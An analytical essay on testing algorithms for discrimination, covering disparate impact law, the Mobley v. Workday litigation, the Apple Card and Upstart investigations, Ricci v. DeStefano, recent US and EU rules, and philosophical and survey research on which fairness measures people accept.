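A refused applicant who sues can offer the lender's impact ratio of 0.79 as evidence of a disparity. The lender can rebut this with its own test, for example by showing that applicants with similar credit records got similar decisions in both groups. It can also cite its testing of the model before launch as evidence of diligence. The applicant can test other models and argue that one would have served the lender as well with a smaller disparity. Caro and Nelson (2024) write in *The Arity of Disparity* that plaintiffs often lose disparate impact cases if they can't show such an alternative.

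Diligence matters little in a disparate impact case, but more when a court is looking for intent or a regulator is deciding whom to investigate.

### Why records matter

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know. An investigator cannot rerun his decision with one detail of the application changed, but can do this with an algorithm and can also examine its training data. Reading the code is not enough, because often the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

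One program scores applicants, and another builds that program from past data. An investigator who has both can trace a gap in selection rates between groups to the outcome the model predicts, the inputs it receives or the way it uses them. Some of the gap may come from differences between the groups that existed before anyone applied. Suppose a model selects 30% of men and 20% of women for sales jobs because it predicts total revenue, which favours people who worked long hours. If retraining it to predict revenue per hour cuts the gap to 4 percentage points, the choice of outcome accounts for 6 of the original 10 points.

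The argument depends on companies keeping every component, including the training data, and letting others examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that unless companies are required to do this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Hiring presents a further difficulty because one company may build the model, hundreds of others hold the applications, and nobody records the applicants' ages.

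### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. It also reports that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. The judge, Rita Lin, let the disparate impact claims proceed but rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

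On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action, which lets people with similar age discrimination claims join one case. The legal standard at this stage is low, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required only substantial allegations that the members were alike. Its immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants, and it did not find that the software discriminates.

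Lin reasoned that Workday's system was a single policy, so its effect on applicants over 40 could be proved for all of them together. Workday had replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, but its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that the claim covered software that takes part in a decision, even if it can't reject anyone by itself. In July 2025 she extended the case to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

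The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, need applicants' ages, scores and outcomes to test Workday's software for age bias. They first asked Workday for the group-membership data it had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that no such data existed, and the magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, accepted this.

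The plaintiffs also asked for the employers' applicant data. On 29 May 2026 Beeler refused, because Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Yet some employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. But Beeler ordered Workday to hand over federal reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. She added that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

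On 10 November 2026 Workday moved to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If the motion succeeds, the collective's members will have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' separate request to represent a class of applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the people who joined the lawsuit. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. If so, the plaintiffs have been unable to run the basic test for age discrimination after more than three years in court.

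Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is limited as evidence because two employers can have the same overall rejection rate even if only one rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Suppose each employer receives equal numbers of older and younger applicants. One rejects 90% of both groups. The other uses the feature and rejects 95% of older applicants and 85% of younger ones, which is also 90% overall. People who join a lawsuit about rejections are also likely to report rejections from both kinds of employer.

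### Secret tests

In the same May 2026 order, Beeler ruled that the plaintiffs could not see Workday's bias-testing data, code or results. She held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, covered all three.

The plaintiffs had objected that the privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains why the objection failed. Beeler relied on a 2004 decision, which held that raw data are not privileged but that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them can be, because those choices reveal legal thinking. Workday said that its lawyers had curated the test data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the results to any regulator.

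Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that a company can't advertise its tests and then hide them. Beeler ruled that mentioning "the mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be unbiased. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who makes that argument puts the privilege over the underlying data at risk. Beeler also rejected the arguments that Workday had lost the privilege by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, or by showing an outside auditor data from one test. Lin upheld her ruling in June 2026.

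A company can therefore tell customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias while withholding the tests from people who say it discriminated against them. Customers can't tell from this statement whether the product is fair, because the company could make it whatever the results were. Withholding the tests doesn't prove that the results were bad either, since a company with good results may also want to protect its lawyers' work.

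A reasonable argument for the privilege is that if plaintiffs could obtain every internal test, some companies would stop testing and so would not find the disparities they need to correct. But a company could also use the privilege to keep its thorough tests private and publish only narrow ones. Houston Harbaugh advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from those for regulators.

US lending rules are better than the *Mobley* ruling because they attach a condition to the privilege that the ruling did not. Lenders get a privilege for certain self-tests, such as sending in testers who pose as borrowers, only if they correct any likely violation they find.

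### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In a simple version, the analyst fits

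outcome = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × credit score + b₃ × income + …,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number b₁ then estimates the difference between women and men with the same credit score, income and so on. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. At its request the bank also explained the decision in every individual complaint it had received, citing factors such as debt, income and missed payments.

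The couples considered themselves financially alike because they shared accounts and assets. The bank compared their individual credit histories, in which one spouse might have a mortgage and several cards and the other a single card. The dispute was about which similarity metric to use, and the department accepted the bank's as lawful.

Controlling for credit history can also hide a disparity. Suppose a bank makes these decisions:

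| Approved | Strong credit record | Weak credit record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 480 of 600 (80%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Women | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

A regression that controls for the credit record finds no difference between men and women, but the impact ratio is 0.83. The regression is good evidence against the claim that the bank treats women worse than equally creditworthy men. It is weaker evidence against a disparate impact claim, because it assumes that the bank's use of credit records is justified, which is one of the things the bank would have to show.

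The department acknowledges that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders use them lawfully. But its report gives no approval rates by sex, no estimate of b₁ and no list of the controls. It also doesn't explain how the analysts knew applicants' sex, which US card issuers generally may not ask about. The regulator's conclusion deserves some weight because the sample was large and it had independent access to the data, but outsiders can't check it.

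### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses information about borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

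Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, describes two kinds of test, one of which looked for close proxies. These are inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected attribute. The monitor did not find sufficient evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but this did not appear to be why they predicted repayment. The monitor warned that inputs might still combine inside the model to form a proxy.

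The second test compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, unlike the regression in the Apple Card case. If a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory model. The approval gap for Black applicants met both conditions. Meeting them did not by itself show a violation, as Relman Colfax had stressed in an earlier report.

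The search varied the model's settings and combinations of inputs. It found an alternative that reduced the disparity for Black applicants, and the monitor thought this alternative would probably have met Upstart's needs. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended the search method for future updates instead of that alternative. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable in an alternative.

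Suppose the current model scores 0.800 for accuracy, and its true performance could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.790 to 0.810. The monitor called this range the Uncertainty Interval. An alternative that scores 0.795 is inside it, so the monitor would treat it as good enough. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them, the margin of error on the difference is

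1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Both models score the same borrowers, so an unusually easy sample helps both, and the correlation ρ is high. With standard errors of 0.005 and a correlation of 0.98, the margin is only 0.002. The measured loss of 0.005 exceeds this margin, so it is statistically significant and Upstart could reject the alternative model.

Upstart's calculation is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than the other. But with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant, and the monitor was asking whether the loss would matter in practice. The monitor's standard is also flawed, because a smaller test sample widens the interval and so permits a worse alternative. It seems more sensible to set the tolerable loss in advance, based on what the lender accepts elsewhere. The monitor gives the example of a lender that keeps using a model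 until its performance has dropped by 5%. Such a lender could hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable in an alternative.

Upstart replied that its business depends on outside lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative model must perform exactly as well, lenders may "rarely if ever" adopt one. The current model has an advantage in that comparison because its developers optimised it for accuracy.

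Upstart also developed its own search method and said it would be effective, but the monitor did not validate it. The company planned to use the method for approval gaps mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. Like pymetrics, Upstart gave outsiders unusual access, and its model's disparities are now on the public record. The regulator that cleared Goldman Sachs, by contrast, published hardly any figures.

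### When a correction is itself discrimination

A company that finds a disparity may break the law by correcting it in the wrong way. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which began when 118 firefighters in New Haven took promotion exams in 2003. These were the pass rates:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

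The impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.59 and 0.54, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the vacant posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and they won in the Supreme Court in 2009 by five votes to four.

The Court accepted that the figures satisfied the first step of a disparate impact case, but held that a statistical disparity alone is "far from a strong basis in evidence" that the city would have lost. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that good cause to doubt the exams should have been enough. Justice Scalia agreed with the majority but thought disparate impact law might be unconstitutional, because it pushes employers to make decisions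 based on race.

Since 1991, a statute has also banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. This makes group-specific thresholds especially risky in hiring.

Changing a model for future applicants is different from discarding results that people have already earned. Kroll and colleagues feared that *Ricci* might bar a company from correcting a model it had already used, while Kim argued that future applicants have no claim to an unchanged one. The opinion partly supports Kim, because it allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. If a developer chooses between two equally accurate models because one has a smaller racial gap, and neither uses race as an input, the company applies the same rule to everybody. On Scalia's view, though, even this choice is suspect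 because the developer made it with racial results in mind.

Some corrections use race more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom are biased. A model that knows applicants' race can learn that Black students do better in college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the law on this isn't entirely clear.

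Upstart made a similar adjustment for colleges before the monitor began testing. It groups colleges by their graduates' average income, but colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group are compared with each other. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for similar colleges, the model treats it like any other college whose graduates earn 10% above average. The adjustment depends on the college's racial make-up, not the borrower's race. *Ricci* doesn't settle whether that distinction is enough.

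If a company searches for alternatives and finds an equally valid model with less disparate impact, it has some of the evidence that New Haven lacked.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, and that September the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations. One concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon driver who said that delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and harmed women more than men. She sued the EEOC, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge its priorities, and suggested that she sue Amazon herself. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order and the ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The EEOC had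 also deleted its guidance on adverse impact in AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Federal agencies went further in 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rule and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued for a narrow reading of Title VII. Workers can still bring their own disparate impact cases, but they now have to pay for the statistical analysis and fight to get data that an EEOC investigator might once have obtained for them.

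Some states have moved in the other direction. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did in response. The rule does not override attorney-client privilege, so an employer may have to choose between keeping its tests secret and using them as evidence. This question could arise in *Mobley*, where Lin allowed claims under California law in June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there.

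Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, gave testing a more formal role. It required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a company followed the act's requirements, including regular impact assessments, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Using a system only to test it for discrimination, or to correct discrimination, did not itself count as discrimination under the act. Legislators postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026 after industry objected.

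Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. An employer there can't escape liability by blaming the software, which is different from offering a test as evidence that the software did not discriminate.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, under strict conditions. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported.

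### Whether tests should count as a defence

The main argument for giving companies credit for testing is that it encourages them to test. Testing creates evidence that can be used against a company, whereas a company that doesn't test can truthfully say that it knew of no disparity. If courts treat both companies alike, they give companies a reason not to test. Testing can also lead to changes. During the monitorship, Upstart began searching for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, and tightened its checks for inputs that could stand in for age.

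One objection is that disparate impact law protects applicants from unjustified barriers, and measuring a barrier doesn't reduce it. Another is that companies control the tests and can choose the metric, pool the data or stop searching early. If merely having run a test were a defence, companies would benefit most from running the weakest tests, which cost the least and find the fewest problems. Relman Colfax similarly warns, in discussing Upstart, that a complicated testing regime could favour process over actual change.

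California's approach answers much of this, because the credit an employer gets for testing depends on the quality of the tests and on what it did about the results. A test can reasonably count in a company's favour if the other side can examine its data and method, but it should count as evidence on a particular issue, not as immunity. If the lender tested its model, found the ratio of 0.79, searched properly for an alternative and kept the records, that is good evidence that it did not intend to discriminate and some evidence that no better model was available. But if the refused applicant then produces a model that approves more people from group B without more defaults, the lender's earlier search does not justify keeping the old one.

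## Which tests people accept as a justification

A court can end a dispute about a fairness test without convincing the applicant that the lender chose the right test. Accountability means owing someone a justification, and Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what should happen when the two sides disagree about what counts as a good justification. A lender could defend its credit scores by citing the past success of its machine-learning methods, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or, in a deliberately fanciful example, divine providence. An applicant could reject these defences because she distrusts machine learning, doubts the science or doesn't believe in God.

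### Public reason

Some of these disagreements are about knowledge, such as whether a bank may rely on a correlation without knowing its cause. Others are about values, such as whether it is fair to judge one person by how other people have behaved. Binns thinks reasonable people can differ on both. Accountability may become a "ritualised compliance procedure" if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual views can veto even an accurate and responsible system.

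His answer is public reason, an idea from political philosophers such as John Rawls. It holds that people who impose rules on others must justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity, and not by contested doctrines. Even if the Pope could communicate directly with God, a state could not legitimately coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic teaching. He argues that the operator of a classifier must likewise defend its factual assumptions and values in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

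Public reason also limits which complaints are valid. Suppose landlords have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from its scoring system. A tenant who loses the advantage has no valid complaint, because religion is not a generally acceptable reason for better treatment in housing.

Binns considers the objection that the law already imposes such principles. He replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that a violation may not be obvious until the operator has to explain itself. He adds that operators of models nobody can interpret can still explain what the models are for, but that an operator who can say only that a neural network produced the decision may fail to justify it.

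On this view, a passed fairness test counts as a justification only if the operator also explains why the measure matters and why the data behind it deserve trust. For example, the lender whose error rates are the same in both groups relies on the principle that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, which nearly everyone could accept. But the lender also assumes that repayment records show who is reliable. An applicant from group B could reasonably reject this assumption if her group got worse loan terms in the past, even if the lender passed the test by a wider margin.

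More than one test often meets the standard of public reason. The applicant who argues for equal approval rates can also appeal to equality of opportunity. Binns leaves the exact principles to debate among equal citizens, so his argument can be used to reject bad justifications but not to choose between two good ones.

### When everyone shares the bias

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects that shared principles may discriminate. She argues that public reason works only in liberal societies, that liberal values are not neutral, and that people rarely notice assumptions everyone around them shares. She therefore wants societies to audit their moral norms from generation to generation. For example, if nearly everyone in a country believed that mothers of young children shouldn't work, an employer could cite that belief to defend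 a model that rejected them, and few people would question it.

Binns can partly answer this, because his standard is what reasonable people could accept, not what most people do accept. By that standard, the rejected mothers have a strong objection even if hardly anyone agrees with them. But whoever decides which objections are reasonable is likely to share the common assumptions, so the problem remains.

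Benton's example is less convincing. She imagines a social media user who writes that Allah is the only God, and asks whether a platform's algorithm should censor the post for conflicting with liberal values. But someone can believe that only one religion is true and still accept others' freedom to practise theirs, so public reason gives the platform no grounds to remove the post. Her remedy, auditing a society's norms, is also incomplete, because auditors need a standard to judge the norms by and she leaves the method to later research. An operator can at least consult the people its test might disadvantage, who are the most likely to notice a bad assumption.

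### What people choose in surveys

Other researchers have studied which tests match people's judgments of fairness. For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms and chose the one they considered more discriminatory in each pair. They based their choices on the algorithms' predictions for ten invented people and the true outcomes. Demographic parity best matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other measure was the best match for more than 4% of participants in either scenario.

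The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most people's choices for crime, and equal accuracy to match the most for cancer. Parity may have matched so many partly because it is easy to check by counting the predictions and ignoring the outcomes. When the researchers displayed the figures for every measure, parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

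Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked participants how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split was about $31,800 and $18,200. The first experiment had 200 participants, and the second had 1,800 and also stated the applicants' race. Participants in both almost always rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one. At those rates, participants in the second experiment rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only if the better applicant was white. Lenders don't usually divide one loan between two strangers, so these answers are weak evidence about how people would judge a classifier that approves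 or refuses loans.

Newer studies have had different results. In *I think this is fair*, 26 people without AI expertise chose fairness measures for a credit-scoring model, and nobody chose demographic parity. Of their 128 choices, 31 were for counterfactual fairness, 28 for measures they designed themselves and 20 for equal opportunity. Twenty people used different measures for different attributes. Participants also wanted to protect attributes that the law doesn't, and 15 wanted to check for bias related to whether an applicant had given a telephone number.

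The "counterfactual fairness" test in that study changes only one attribute, so it is really the attribute-flip test. The lender that used only postcodes would pass it despite very unequal approval rates, so people can prefer a test that misses the kind of discrimination they are worried about.

The 2019 participants judged finished results, while these 26 people chose from a list of rules the researchers had explained to them. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, and it means an operator could probably find a survey to support almost any test.

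Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, found that 89% of 837 crowdworkers showed no particular preference on three fairness measures when choosing between job-matching models. This is weak evidence of indifference. Nearly 95% of the participants said they had experience developing machine-learning models, which is not typical of job applicants. Yokota and Nakao also gave each person a single weight for the ratio of Black to white selection rates. Someone who wants equal rates would like this ratio to rise from 0.8 but fall from 1.2, so their weight could be near zero even if they cared a lot about parity.

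### Where people agree and where they split

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 US residents to rate an algorithm used for hiring or bail decisions. Depending on the version they read, the algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. A fourth version did not describe whom the algorithm favoured. Participants of all political views and races approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring the privileged.

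Participants disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated doing so as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as poorly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, participants split by race, and non-white participants were more favourable than white ones. Telling participants about past discrimination beforehand made no difference.

An operator can therefore expect broad support for treating similar people alike, and a dispute if it sets different thresholds for different groups. But the scenarios stated that the people compared had similar qualifications or criminal records, so participants never had to decide who was similar. People disagree about that when someone has to write a similarity metric.

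### How the stakes and the setting matter

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms. One was 94% accurate overall (89% for women and 99% for men), another was 91% accurate (90% for women and 92% for men), and the third was 86% accurate for both sexes. More people chose the most accurate algorithm for skin cancer than for flu symptoms, and more chose it for jail terms than for bail amounts. But the equal algorithm was less accurate than the 94% one for women as well as men, so these choices don't show that people cared less about equality when the stakes were high. They may have objected to achieving equality by lowering accuracy for both sexes.

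Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each considered one of four settings, and some of them had to choose between accuracy and fairness:

| Setting | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable | Put accuracy before fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |
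| Health insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |

A company could easily misuse the last column. The researchers described bias as favouring brunettes to avoid loaded language, and people might answer differently about race. The fairest option also came with "highly incorrect" results, whereas in experiments on real data, fairness often reduces accuracy only slightly. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 100 people answered the question in each setting. The difference between 80% and 68% then has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the order of the settings is uncertain.

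The other columns show that participants significantly preferred a human decision in every setting except insurance, often because a person can consider circumstances that the data leave out. No fairness test can fix this problem, because an applicant who objects to automated decisions in general won't be satisfied by learning that the software has equal error rates.

People's answers also depend on what they know about the cause of a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 85 mostly technical participants figures for a cancer-detection system. In one example, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

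When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants were not shown their accuracy, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants rated the system that kept the gap highest on average. This is odd because a system with 88% accuracy for both races would help race B without hurting race A, although its average rating was not significantly lower. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the first figures they saw as a baseline. If so, a vendor could make a disparity seem more acceptable by presenting it as the starting point. The preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant when the race with better results had supplied more of the training data, which suggests that people are less willing to accept a gap caused by poor data.

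The size of a gap may matter less to the public than to regulators. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), crowdworkers chose which cases of possible bias in AI agents most needed further review. Their priorities barely correlated with the size of the gap for race (0.04) or gender (0.06), but they gave more priority to cases with higher stakes.

### Acceptance and justice

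Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate measure is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in a given setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair, and that their opinions can serve as a "ground truth". The objection is sound, because a survey can't show that a decision was just. A survey can still show whether people understand a test and accept it as a justification. An operator needs to know this, because a justification that applicants can't follow is of little use to them.

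The study by Lima and colleagues shows the danger of deciding by majority vote. Two-thirds of its participants were white, and white and non-white participants disagreed about favouring marginalised groups in bail decisions. A majority vote would probably have adopted the white participants' view. Under public reason, a court that used an algorithm that favoured these groups, or refused to, would have to answer the objections of those who disagreed, even if they were a minority.

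### How specialists choose a measure

*I think this is fair* also reviews research on how AI specialists choose fairness measures. They tend to pick measures that are popular and easy to calculate, or reuse those from an earlier evaluation. They often apply the same measure to every attribute, and limit the difference between groups using the four-fifths rule or a maximum of 10 percentage points. A measure's convenience gives a refused applicant no reason to accept the result, so the specialist needs a separate argument that the measure suits the decision.

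Auditors have a similar freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules for hiring audits largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements, data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems they faced. They work for an audit firm and built software to help employers comply with the law, so they know these problems first-hand but also have a commercial interest in the subject.

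Lack of data is a common complaint. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that auditors struggle to get enough good-quality data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) also describes uncertainty about which fairness measure fits the context. It cites the 2024 study of New York's auditors by Groves and colleagues on disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. People who accept an audit's fairness measure may therefore still reject the audit because they don't trust the auditor.

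Auditors can also face personal risks. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), people who collected data without a company's help described taking great care to protect themselves from lawsuits and retaliation. Auditors on a company's staff may also take some risk. Some interviewees distrusted reforms that would let online platforms decide which data to release, and one wanted an exemption from the main US anti-hacking law instead.

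An auditor paid by the client has a different reason for caution, because the client can hire someone else next year. Where the rules leave so much to the auditor's judgement, a company can look for an auditor whose choices suit it, without asking anyone to falsify a number. Pressure from clients could explain why Gerchick and colleagues found no failing result among New York's published audits, but another possible explanation is that employers dropped tools after bad results or never published those audits.
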